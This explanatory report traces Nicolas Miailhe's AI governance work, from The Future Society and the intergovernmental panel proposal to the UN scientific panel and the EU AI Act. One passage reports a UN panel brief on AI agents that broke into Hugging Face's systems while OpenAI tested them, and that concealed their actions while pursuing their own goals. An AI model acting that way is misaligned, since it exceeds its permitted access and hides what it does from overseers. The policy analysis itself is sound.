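# Nicolas Miailhe on the Global Governance of AI: His Work through The Future Society, PRISM Eval and AI Safety Connect

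## Who is Nicolas Miailhe, and how did he first describe the problem of AI?

Nicolas Miailhe is a French specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) governance. In 2014 he started The Future Society (TFS), one of the first think tanks devoted to AI policy, at the Harvard Kennedy School, and he ran it until December 2023. In 2024 he co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris company that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He and Cyrus Hodes, a long-standing collaborator, also run AI Safety Connect, a series of invitation-only meetings that began at the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

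Most of Miailhe's work concerns the shortage of international rules for AI, which a handful of companies in two countries build but which affects people everywhere. He has tried to address this mainly by proposing new institutions, including an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate science panel. In his early accounts of the problem, from 2017 and 2018, he discussed jobs and the balance of power between states, and largely set aside the most advanced forms of AI, which now preoccupy him.

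### From the defence industry to a think tank

Miailhe studied and worked in defence before he turned to AI. Foresight Institute's *Nicolas Miailhe* page lists a bachelor's degree in European affairs and international relations from Sciences Po Strasbourg, a master's in defence, geostrategy and industrial dynamics from Panthéon-Assas University, and a master's in public administration from Harvard. Before Harvard, according to the Tufts Institute for Global Leadership, he was regional director for South Asia at Safran Sagem, a French aerospace and defence company. In *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe* (Mac Donald, 2023), he said that fifteen years of work on industrial cooperation and technology transfer had shown him where AI was heading, and that the lack of international rules for it drove him to leave industry to study.

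He gave that account nine years after the event, and older profiles suggest he turned to AI more gradually. The Tufts profile dates TFS's "AI Initiative" to 2015, a year after the think tank was founded, and a biographical note from 2017 lists urban innovation and civic engagement among his specialties. AI seems to have begun as one of TFS's subjects and later become its main one.

Sources differ on whether Miailhe founded or co-founded TFS. The profile *Nicolas Miailhe* on the OECD's AI policy site says he "founded and ran" it. The OECD's event speaker page, also titled *Nicolas Miailhe*, calls him "Founder & President" in the heading but says in the text that he co-founded it. "Co-founder" is the safer term because TFS called him that in its tax filing for 2024. Neither that filing nor the fuller profiles name the other founders.

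TFS was small for most of the years Miailhe ran it. Siviq's *The Future Society Inc*, which reproduces the organisation's tax filings, gives its revenue as $20,100 in 2016, the year it was incorporated, $469,326 in 2019 and about $2.2 million in 2023, his last year in charge. In 2024, under Nicolas Moës as executive director, revenue reached $3.4 million. TFS then had seven employees on its own payroll and reported eleven people working abroad. The 2024 filing still lists Miailhe as president, although he had given up the chief executive's job, and gives his pay as $19,000, compared with $163,600 for Moës.

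TFS also came to rely more on grants and donations. According to InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*, services brought in two-thirds of its revenue in 2019. By 2024 service income had fallen to $40,000, and grants and donations made up nearly all the rest. InfluenceWatch lists the Mozilla, Minderoo and Silicon Valley Community foundations among the early donors, along with a $250,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in 2022. Cause IQ's *The Future Society* page adds a later $1 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $300,000 from the Laidir Foundation.

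Miailhe told Mac Donald that philanthropic money comes with conditions and that nobody elects philanthropists, but he saw no alternative while bureaucracies innovate badly and companies pursue short-term profit. In the same interview, a year after the McGovern Foundation gave TFS a grant, he praised the "exceptional leadership" of the foundation's president, Vilas Dhar.

### Data, machine learning and a coming oligopoly

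In 2017 Miailhe edited a special issue of the journal *FACTS Reports*, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in the City*. It opens with *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Hodes. AI research was by then about sixty years old, so they had to explain why it had suddenly begun to work.

They traced the revival to the convergence of big data, machine learning and cloud computing. Computing power at a given price had doubled roughly every two years for decades, which put processors into phones and everyday objects. These devices produced a growing stream of data. Internet protocols and virtual machines then let companies offer supercomputing on demand. Machine learning, an old branch of computer science in which programs find patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules, now had enough examples and enough computing power to use them.

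Miailhe and Hodes based their economic forecast on that mechanism. If a program needs millions of pictures before it can recognise a car, the firm with the most pictures wins, and the size of its database matters more than the length of its code. Users supply the data in their daily lives, so a large consumer market becomes an industrial asset. Miailhe and Hodes therefore expected a "global oligopoly" of about a dozen American and Chinese firms. They named ten: Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi in China. Each would build a network of customers around an "AI tap" that it controlled.

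Miailhe and Hodes's forecast of concentration has held up better than their 2017 list of companies. Anu Bradford, writing for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri (2026)), puts the combined stock-market value of the six largest American technology firms at $20 trillion in January 2026. One of the six is the chip designer Nvidia, then worth $4.5 trillion. The 2017 list omits Nvidia, even though the essay discusses the graphics processors used to train AI. It also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which started out with a mass consumer platform. This suggests that Miailhe and Hodes overrated private databases and underrated computing power and the capital to buy it.

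In the same essay, Miailhe and Hodes wrote that most experts define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to "perform any intellectual tasks that a human can perform". They classed all existing AI as narrow because each system worked only within the setting for which people had programmed it. This included AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best go players in 2016. Expert guesses about when AGI would arrive ranged from ten years to never. Miailhe and Hodes wrote of its advent "later this century" and expected it to multiply AI's social and economic consequences at least tenfold. They also described a possible "intelligence explosion", in which a self-improving system would far surpass people, with potentially existential consequences. But they excluded AGI and superintelligence from the rest of their analysis and asked for "transparency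 and moderation" in the debate.

That scope was defensible in 2017, when the best systems played board games and labelled photographs, but his views have since changed most on this point. In *Velocity Shock*, a podcast interview recorded in June 2026, Hammond-Errey (2026) asked him which conversation about AI people would later regret not having had. He named loss of control over how these systems develop, and said the conversation should have started much earlier.

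### Making the revolution "work for everyone"

With AGI set aside, the pressing question was employment. TFS titled a 2017 report *Making the AI Revolution Work for Everyone*, and Miailhe set out policies for doing so in *The Policy Challenges of Automation*, an article in the same special issue. Borrowing terms from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, he wrote that AI might bring "creative destruction", in which new and better jobs replace the old ones, or "destructive creation", which hollows out the middle class.

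Estimates of how many jobs could be automated varied widely. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were susceptible to automation within two decades. An OECD paper of 2016 put the share at 9 per cent on average across 21 countries. Much of the gap arose because Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations, while the OECD paper looked at the separate tasks within each job. Miailhe concluded that nobody could yet say where the losses would fall, so policy should cover the whole economy first and become more targeted as evidence came in.

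His recommendations are addressed to governments:

- **Tax.** He favoured progressive taxation to offset a shift of income from labour to capital. He advised against a narrow tax on robots, which might slow growth and end in court.
- **Safety nets.** Workers who change jobs often would need health cover, pensions and access to credit that do not depend on one employer. He warned that raising minimum wages indiscriminately could speed up automation.
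- **Retraining.** He wanted much higher spending, financed by taxes on capital. A White House estimate gave the scale: a sixfold increase in American funding for job training would retrain another 2.5 million people a year.
- **Education.** Schools should teach data and AI literacy, and teachers should become coaches and mentors more than suppliers of content.

He set out the arguments for and against universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, but took no side. He pointed to a trial in Finland, where 2,000 unemployed people were to receive €560 a month for two years whether or not they found work.

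Most of this was mainstream centre-left economics, and the article relies heavily on reports from the Obama White House. Miailhe wanted to pay for the transition by taxing capital, but in the essay on oligopoly he and Hodes expected a dozen firms in two countries to own the most valuable capital. A government that hosts none of those firms has much less to tax, a problem the article leaves open. Domestic policy could not solve it, and in 2018 he turned to relations between states.

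### The return of empires

Miailhe (2018) asked in the subtitle of *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* whether AI was bringing about "the return of empires". The article, published in Ifri's journal *Politique étrangère*, opens with Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Miailhe makes the more modest claim that technology and power have long reinforced each other and that AI speeds up the cycle.

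He attributes three features to historical empires. They exercise power over a wide territory. Their centre ranks above the regions it administers and often wants to expand. They also pursue a political project through economic, institutional and ideological influence.

Miailhe uses "digital empire" to mean an association between multinational companies and a state. The state pays for the basic science, the companies build on it and grow, and the state supports or controls them "to varying degrees". He thought that AI might concentrate economic power, although many people had expected digital technology to spread it, because economies of scale favour companies and countries that are already large. An economic lead can then increase military and political strength. He thought the likely result was a return to a "logic of blocs", with an American and a Chinese empire each organised on a continental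 scale.

His forecast for Africa was firmer than his forecast for Europe. He thought Europe could still multiply its investment and rebuild its digital sovereignty, or settle for alliances that would amount to "cyber-vassalization". He gave Africa no such alternative, describing it as already a "vast battleground" and "clearly threatened with 'cyber-colonization'".

The word "empire" is the weak point, because classical empires governed territory and American technology firms do not govern Europe. The argument relies on inequality between centre and periphery, which "dependence" would describe less dramatically. "Empire" also assumes that each empire has a single centre, which is easier to show for China than for the United States.

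### Was the race a fantasy?

Charles Thibout, a French political scientist, offered a very different reading in the same year. In *Artificial intelligence, a geopolitics of fantasies*, Thibout (2018) argued that the international competition over AI rests on fantasies about what the technology can do. In his view, national myths attach religious hopes to AI, and politics turns those hopes into confrontation.

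A year later, Thibout (2019) gave the history in *La compétition mondiale de l'intelligence artificielle*. The Pentagon began funding AI research at MIT in 1962 and had almost stopped by the mid-1970s for lack of results. Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project of 1982 frightened the Americans and Europeans into starting new programmes, which also disappointed. China paid AI little attention until AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Go is a Chinese game with old military associations, so defeat by a Google program came as a shock, and Beijing published a national AI plan in July 2017. Governments repeatedly funded AI out of fear of a rival, before the technology had proved itself.

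This explains well why governments joined the race, but it does not show that what they were competing for was imaginary. AI's record of disappointment was a reasonable guide in 2019 but no longer is. In his 2026 interview, Miailhe could point to a billion daily users and the use of AI in defence.

Thibout's account of companies and states has held up better. In the liberal democracies, he wrote, governments had handed so much of their technological base to private firms that many could obtain AI only with those firms' consent. In China, the Communist Party set the direction and companies followed it. The government put Baidu in charge of autonomous vehicles, Alibaba of smart cities and Tencent of medical imaging. Miailhe wrote that states support or control their companies "to varying degrees", which covers both arrangements but leaves out the most important difference between them. If there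 is an American digital empire, it is unclear whether Washington or the companies run it.

### The thesis in 2026

Miailhe gave Hammond-Errey the same account in new terms, saying that the United States and China now form a "G2" of AI superpowers, set apart by the size of their markets and investments. He added that the term was probably a little exaggerated.

The two are far from equal, at least in computing capacity. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, makes far fewer of them than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. China has the data and vast consumer market that Miailhe and Hodes treated as the decisive assets in 2017, but chips hold it back.

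He now sounds more pessimistic about Europe and proposes a broader remedy. He places the continent at the periphery of an AI economy led from the Asia-Pacific region, and he called it "literally crazy" to build nations and schools on access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Confrontations Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is Leading Us Toward New Bipolar Geopolitics* (2025) similarly describes American AI as turning the EU into a "dependent ally", which is close to what he meant by vassalization, though it is an essay and does not measure that dependence.

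In 2018 Miailhe told Europe to invest or submit. By 2026 he was talking about "middle powers", countries too small to keep pace alone that might keep some control of their future by working together. He said self-sufficiency would not work because digital economies are already too dependent on one another.

His best example is South Korea, which is central to the semiconductor supply chain, makes memory chips that AI computing depends on, and chose to ally its phone industry with Google's Android instead of competing with it. The empires thesis is built on economies of scale, so it does not predict that a fairly small economy would gain leverage by making itself hard to replace, as Korea did.

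The phrase from Miailhe's African forecast caught on. Badaoui (2021), in *Intelligence artificielle et cyber-colonisation*, a paper for a Moroccan think tank, used it for the technological dependence that foreign-owned data centres and other installations impose on the continent. Much of that dependence remains. *Africa's digital edge* (2026), a brief from EUISS, the EU's security research institute, still raises questions about who finances and maintains Africa's digital infrastructure, where its data sits and whose technical standards apply. But the brief also says the African Union wants to create a single digital market by 2030 and to take part in the digital economy as a producer, "not merely a consumer". Miailhe's image of a battleground had largely left out African governments' own plans.

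## Which international institutions did he argue for, and what became of them?

If two digital empires were forming, other countries needed some way to influence the rules. In *AI & Global Governance*, a December 2018 blog post for the United Nations University, Miailhe (2018) called for an intergovernmental panel on AI (IPAI) modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. President Emmanuel Macron of France had already proposed such a panel in March, and France and Canada had announced plans for one about two weeks before Miailhe's post.

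Their version became a partnership for practical AI projects, which later merged with the OECD's work on AI. In 2025 the UN set up a body much closer to what Miailhe had described.

### Facts before agreement

Miailhe's case for international institutions starts from the race between states to host the few companies that he expected to dominate AI. A state that responds to its citizens' demands for safety, ethics and privacy may fall behind in the short term, and he thought this could happen to Europe. Other governments then have a reason to relax their standards, which could set off a "global race to the bottom".

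Countries also differ in how much risk they will accept. Miailhe cited a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC, in which people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let a robot perform major surgery on them. He thought this was partly because people who lack basic services have more to gain from an imperfect machine. Rules that suit Germany might look like an obstacle to development in Nigeria.

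He proposed establishing the facts first. The IPCC had built a scientific consensus that governments later drew on to negotiate the Paris Agreement. An IPAI could likewise supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks", and governments could then make rules wherever they found common ground.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Shared facts help when governments disagree about what is happening, but much less when they agree about a danger and each fears that a rival will gain by ignoring it. Miailhe began with the second problem. The climate precedent was also slow. The IPCC was founded in 1988, and the Paris Agreement came 27 years later, in 2015.

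Miailhe wanted a mix of "soft" and "hard" instruments alongside a panel, which he did not think would be enough on its own. Soft instruments, such as industry standards, codes of conduct and ethical principles, are not binding but can change as the technology does. His example was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from the engineers' association IEEE, where he sat on three committees. Hard instruments, such as laws and treaties, oblige everyone to meet the same standard, so careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. His example was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which he thought could become a global "gold standard".

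He regarded the IPCC as largely a success but did not want to copy its faults. Critics had complained that its statements of certainty were imprecise and that value judgements affected how its authors applied them. Miailhe also wanted closer scrutiny of "grey literature", meaning work not peer reviewed or published in a scientific journal. Some of it was sound, such as reports by national academies, but some writing on AI was fear-mongering. He also wanted an IPAI to be more transparent and more open to civil society "without imploding".

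### The Global Civic Debate

Three months earlier, TFS's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had presented the IPAI as a recommendation from the public. The report summarises seven months of discussion in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, with 21 events online and offline. About 2,200 people took part, submitting 1,291 written proposals and casting 2,074 votes. The 17 partner organisations included the IEEE, the French data protection authority and the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent.

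TFS based its recommendations on this material. It wanted an IPAI to establish the facts, and a centre on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to turn the panel's advice into projects. It called for a move from the United States "versus" China to the United States "with" China, to narrow the gap between their technical standards and business models. It was cautious about binding agreements, and proposed only to explore whether treaties were needed on matters such as data flows, drones and lethal autonomous weapons. Other ideas from 2018, such as using blockchains to secure data, now look more dated.

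The participants volunteered, so the debate can show the range of hopes and worries in an interested group, but not what people in any country thought. Those worries included losing control over AI, a fear Miailhe now puts at the centre of his work. Only 702 participants wrote anything, and participants cast fewer than one vote each on average. TFS, which itself supported the IPAI, then selected and combined the results.

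TFS also overstated the figures when it reused them. In a 2018 workshop proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, Miailhe's team wrote that the debate had produced more than 3,300 proposals. The original summary gives that as the number of "contributions", which is roughly the total of written proposals and votes.

### Dubai and the OECD AI Principles

In February 2018 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosted the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable in Dubai, during its annual World Government Summit. TFS's own accounts of its role differ. Its press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), credits the UAE's AI minister with leading the event and describes TFS as an invited helper. In the workshop proposal later that year, Miailhe's team wrote that TFS had "led the organisation". The reported attendance also changed,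 from "almost 100" in the press release to "over 100" in the proposal.

The organiser and the host were closely connected in any case. Hodes appears in the press release as the director of TFS's AI Initiative and in the workshop proposal as a government speaker from the Asia-Pacific region.

The second roundtable, on 10 February 2019, was larger, with 250 attendees according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* page. The organisers set up 14 expert groups, on subjects from AI in the courts to the development of AGI, and assigned the IPAI to one of them. In *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, Havrda (2019), who chaired a subcommittee on economic and social change, reported support for a "CERN for AI", a shared project to build AGI. His subcommittee also discussed taxing companies on the attention their products take from users. The organisers hoped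 to create the world's authoritative forum on AI governance, but the experts could not commit any government to their ideas.

A smaller meeting in the same hotel had more effect. The OECD's expert group on AI, known as AIGO, met there on 8 and 9 February to finish a draft of principles for trustworthy AI. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecoms regulator who attended both events, reported to his agency that the experts reviewed the whole text and approved it in general terms (Juárez Mojica, 2019). A subgroup he helped to moderate completed a definition of AI, which had to be technically sound, clear to non-specialists and flexible enough to remain valid as new technologies appeared.

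The draft then went to the OECD's governing council, which adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. They are not legally binding, and consist of five recommendations to governments and five principles for the people who build and use AI. The five principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability.

Miailhe's own contribution is hard to measure. His 2022 OECD speaker profile lists him as an invited expert in AIGO and its successor, ONE AI, but does not connect him with any particular passage. The discussions at the roundtable, which TFS was developing with the UAE government, cannot have shaped the draft, because the experts had approved it the day before. The roundtable's preparatory calls over the preceding months might have had some influence.

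The definition has lasted well, though its wording has changed. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces official definitions from the OECD through the EU's AI Act to the UN panel's first report, and argues that successive revisions have obscured the people who design these systems.

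### From the IPAI to a partnership

The French and Canadian IPAI differed from the IPCC from the beginning. Its mission, according to the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to support and guide "the responsible adoption of AI". It would write reports at its members' request, on subjects such as data, trust and the future of work. This meant that it would promote AI as well as assess it, and that the governments requesting the reports could avoid awkward subjects.

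The French government's discussion draft, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, set out how the panel would be organised. A steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society would meet two or three times a year, so companies would help oversee a body that assessed their products. Experts would meet annually to produce a report, working groups would address particular topics, and participants would uphold a declaration of shared values.

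The plan became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 15 founding members, including the United States and the EU, launched in June 2020. The new name left out the word "panel", and GPAI gave up most of the ambition to be an IPCC for AI. It brought experts together to work on practical projects, and the OECD hosted its secretariat.

Miailhe joined GPAI as an appointed expert. By 2022, according to the OECD profile, he represented civil society on its steering committee and co-led GPAI's committee on climate action and biodiversity. Finding uses for AI in climate policy is closer to the development-goals centre that TFS proposed in 2018 than to a panel that establishes facts.

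In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work in a single partnership of 44 countries under the GPAI name. This made sense, since the two already shared a secretariat and many members. But China and most developing countries remained outside. Miailhe had wanted a panel that could find common ground between rivals, and GPAI never had the membership for that.

### The UN's scientific panel

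Miailhe was an early advocate of the idea, but there is little basis for calling him the source of the UN's version. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, were among those proposing an expert panel on AI safety that would build consensus on the most important risks (Suleyman and Cuéllar, 2023). Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN's panel directly to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

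The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and shorter thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation.

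The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the choice of members was more contentious. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

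The panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Members had written it in about a month and a half, Ressa said in a briefing transcribed by the United Nations. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's capabilities were improving faster than the methods for managing its risks. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

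A thematic brief followed on 21 September. It covered AI agents that, while OpenAI was testing them, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel has scheduled its next annual report for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page.

| Feature | Miailhe's IPAI (2018) | UN panel (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Facts and benchmarks to prepare the way for global rules | Yearly synthesis of existing research, without recommendations |
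| Members | A large, global group of experts from many disciplines | 40 experts from 37 countries |
| Scope | Much broader than the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons | All subjects except military AI |
| Governments | Intergovernmental, like the IPCC | Governments appoint the members but do not approve the findings |
| Uncertainty | Clearer than in the IPCC's reports | No graded scale of confidence |
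| Grey literature | Closer scrutiny than at the IPCC | Preprints and company posts beside journal articles, with no published rule for weighing them |
| Openness | More transparency and a larger role for civil society | Donors named without amounts; members' interests not published |

The UN panel matches Miailhe's design best in its purpose and breadth, and worst in the methods he wanted to improve. The IPCC at least grades its confidence in each finding. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) urged the UN panel to do the same and to publish how it weighs evidence and settles disagreements. The criticism did not come from opponents of the panel, since Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating it.

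The panel could hardly do without grey literature, because much of the evidence on frontier AI appears first, or only, in preprints and company reports. But the danger has changed since 2018, when Miailhe worried about articles that spread fear. Tucker and other critics would now worry more about companies that assess their own products.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns against such self-assessment but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

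### Inclusive, fast and rigorous at once

The main objection to an IPCC for AI is that it must be inclusive, fast and rigorous, and each of these makes the others harder to achieve. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, describes this difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, which is slow but gives them a stake in the result. The UN's AI panel reports every year without their approval, so it is faster and more independent but loses much of that review. Its thematic briefs receive even less scientific scrutiny.

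Breadth also has a drawback. Ressa called the preliminary report "the minimum we all agree on" because contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Tucker and his co-authors reply that the panel's job includes recording disagreement, which consensus hides.

The co-chairs defend both the speed of the report and the panel's decision to make no recommendations. The report's figures ran only to May, which Ressa thought already felt like a while ago by July, so a slower report would have been less accurate because its figures would have been older. She also argued that a panel that makes no recommendations can be useful in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

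Before the panel existed, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested dividing the work between experts and states. Experts without direct ties to government or industry would write the annual report and include every credible position. A council of 40 states would approve it, by a two-thirds majority if necessary, and any state could add a dissenting footnote. Printing disagreements is quicker and more informative than negotiating them away, so this would ease the conflict between breadth and speed. But the plan would also let two-thirds of the council rewrite a scientific finding, and the UN panel is better off without that rule.

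Another reply is to give different bodies different jobs. Bengio also chairs a separate, narrower assessment of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers. This assessment can go into more depth, while the UN panel represents more of the world. But Bengio leads both, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

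The September brief tested how well the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could judge a recent event. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. That is partly unfair, since the panel acknowledged the security failure. But the panel has not published its method, so readers cannot tell how it decided which problem was graver.

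Better procedures would not change the American vote. The United States is the leading AI power, with 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to estimates cited in the panel's preliminary report. Miailhe had expected rivals to accept shared facts more readily than shared rules, but the United States opposed the panel before it had published any findings. In February 2026 the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach", objecting to any UN involvement in governing AI.

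## How did The Future Society try to turn principles into binding rules?

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 were not binding, and Miailhe had argued the year before that non-binding instruments of this kind needed binding ones beside them. TFS spent the following years working towards binding rules. It ran a yearly conference on AI and the law, helped UNESCO train judges, lobbied for strict duties in the EU's AI Act and, in 2025, helped organise a campaign for international prohibitions.

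Miailhe's part shrank as the work came closer to binding law. He helped steer the conference and spoke for the course, but Nicolas Moës, who later succeeded him, led the work on the AI Act. Miailhe had stepped down as chief executive long before the campaign began. The EU duties are the firmest result so far, though TFS was only one of many groups that had asked for them. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

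### From courts to general-purpose AI

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law began in 2019 and takes place under the patronage of the Greek president. The Roundtable's 2022 programme lists two founders, TFS and ELONtech, which is a group of lawyers and researchers who study new technology. *Digital revolution and legal evolution* (Kritikos, 2021) adds a third, the IEEE's standards arm.

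The early meetings dealt with courts. The Jain Family Institute's *AI and the rule of law* describes one in Athens, where participants looked for common ground among the many ethical principles for AI and discussed how to apply them in legal systems. More than 700 people attended the online edition in November 2020. According to Kritikos, who reported on it for the European Parliament's research service, speakers agreed that nobody should accept legal decisions from opaque algorithms without a clear chain of accountability. They also wanted the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe to cooperate more closely, using measures ranging from self-regulation to law. Eva Kaili, the member of the European Parliament who chaired its technology panel, called for a European legal framework on AI similar to the GDPR, which Miailhe had cited as a model in 2018.

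By December 2022 the organisers had moved the main event to the European Parliament in Brussels, where the AI Act was under negotiation. Moës moderated a panel on how to make the Act enforceable. Another panel, which included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussed how the law should treat general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks.

A year later, after ChatGPT's release, these models were the main subject. George Washington University's *Athens Roundtable* (2023) announced a meeting in Washington on the risks of foundation models and generative AI. GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023) reports that five members of Congress spoke. Senator Brian Schatz wanted labels on AI-generated content and a federal commission to work out how to regulate AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted to ban deceptive AI content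 meant to influence federal elections. Both senators were already pursuing these measures in Congress, so the Roundtable gave them a platform but did not originate the ideas.

The seventh edition, in London in December 2025, brought together 140 people. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) lists what the participants thought governments could agree on: international red lines, common systems for reporting AI incidents, and the use of incident data to decide where to set those red lines. According to the report, strengthening existing international forums would be more valuable than relying mainly on new ones, although Miailhe had become known for proposing a new one.

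He sat on the Roundtable's four-person steering committee in 2022 and gave opening remarks alongside Kaili. The Paris Peace Forum's speaker profile *Nicolas Miailhe* calls him "a driving force" behind the event, a description he probably wrote himself. The 2022 programme reports more than 3,600 participants from 120 countries since 2019, but attendance is weak evidence of influence. The co-hosts that year included Amazon Web Services, which sells AI and had a speaker on the panel about future-proof rules. Companies can lobby regulators at meetings like this as well as face their questions.

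### A course for judges

A law on AI achieves little if judges cannot apply it, and courts were already using AI. Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI* mentions programs that search for precedents and others that help judges decide the length of a sentence or estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. UNESCO and TFS launched their free online course on AI and the rule of law at the 2021 Roundtable and opened it to students in March 2022. The National Judicial College, an American school for judges, hosted the course, and the Open Society Foundations supported it financially.

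The course is for judges, prosecutors and public lawyers. Atingi, a learning platform that hosts it, also lists policymakers, academics and social workers as part of its audience. The course has six modules and is available in seven languages. Students learn why AI matters to the justice system, how courts can adopt it responsibly and how it affects the role of judges. The fifth module covers freedom of expression, privacy and equality, according to the European Training Platform, an EU site for legal professionals. The sixth covers the main ethical principles for AI and how people who work in the justice system can apply them.

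UNESCO says the course has reached more than 5,900 judicial operators in 142 countries. The European Training Platform's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* entry gives this figure without a date and does not include the number who finished. The coverage is wide but thin, averaging about 42 people per country. UNESCO's older programme on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists has trained over 36,000 judicial actors since 2013.

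Miailhe promoted the course publicly, saying at its launch that it would help people in the justice system "navigate AI's opportunities as well as manage the risks". UNESCO has since changed partners, and in 2026 it launched a new course on AI and justice that it had developed with the University of Oxford (Pingen, 2026, *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*).

### Graded duties in the AI Act

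The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, so software for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. The same model can write poems and screen job applicants, and the company that builds it may not know how its customers plan to use it. If the law regulates only the use, the duties fall on the customers, who cannot see how the model works.

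TFS proposed to regulate the models themselves, with duties that grow with the risk. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint by a team that included Moës, set out three tiers:

- **Generative AI systems**, the products built on top of models, would have the lightest duties. TFS counted more than 400 providers.
- **Type-I models**, general-purpose but short of the cutting edge, would have more. About 14 companies made them.
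- **Type-II models**, the cutting edge, would have to meet every requirement. About ten companies made these.

TFS proposed dividing models by how general their abilities are. Nobody had a good measure of generality, so it suggested using the amount of computing that went into training until a better measure was available. Companies know this amount in advance because it largely determines what they spend.

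In December 2023, as negotiations on the Act reached their last round, The Future Society estimated the cost of such duties to see whether they would hurt innovation. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used the European Parliament's text, the strictest version proposed, and assumed that a company would need five extra staff for three months to test a model, plus outside evaluators, documentation and a quality management system. The total came to 0.22 per cent of the roughly €457 million needed to build GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. For smaller models, trained with about 10^24 operations, the figure was 1.34 per cent.

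TFS acknowledged that its numbers are rough, and one of its assumptions favors its case. It assigned every developer the same €41 million wage bill, derived from OpenAI's accounts. Wages make up two-thirds of the assumed investment in the smallest models, so compliance would take a considerably larger share of investment at a company with a smaller wage bill. Even so, the few companies at the top could bear a cost several times higher. TFS did not estimate the cost of a delayed launch or the exposure of trade secrets, which was one of the industry's main worries.

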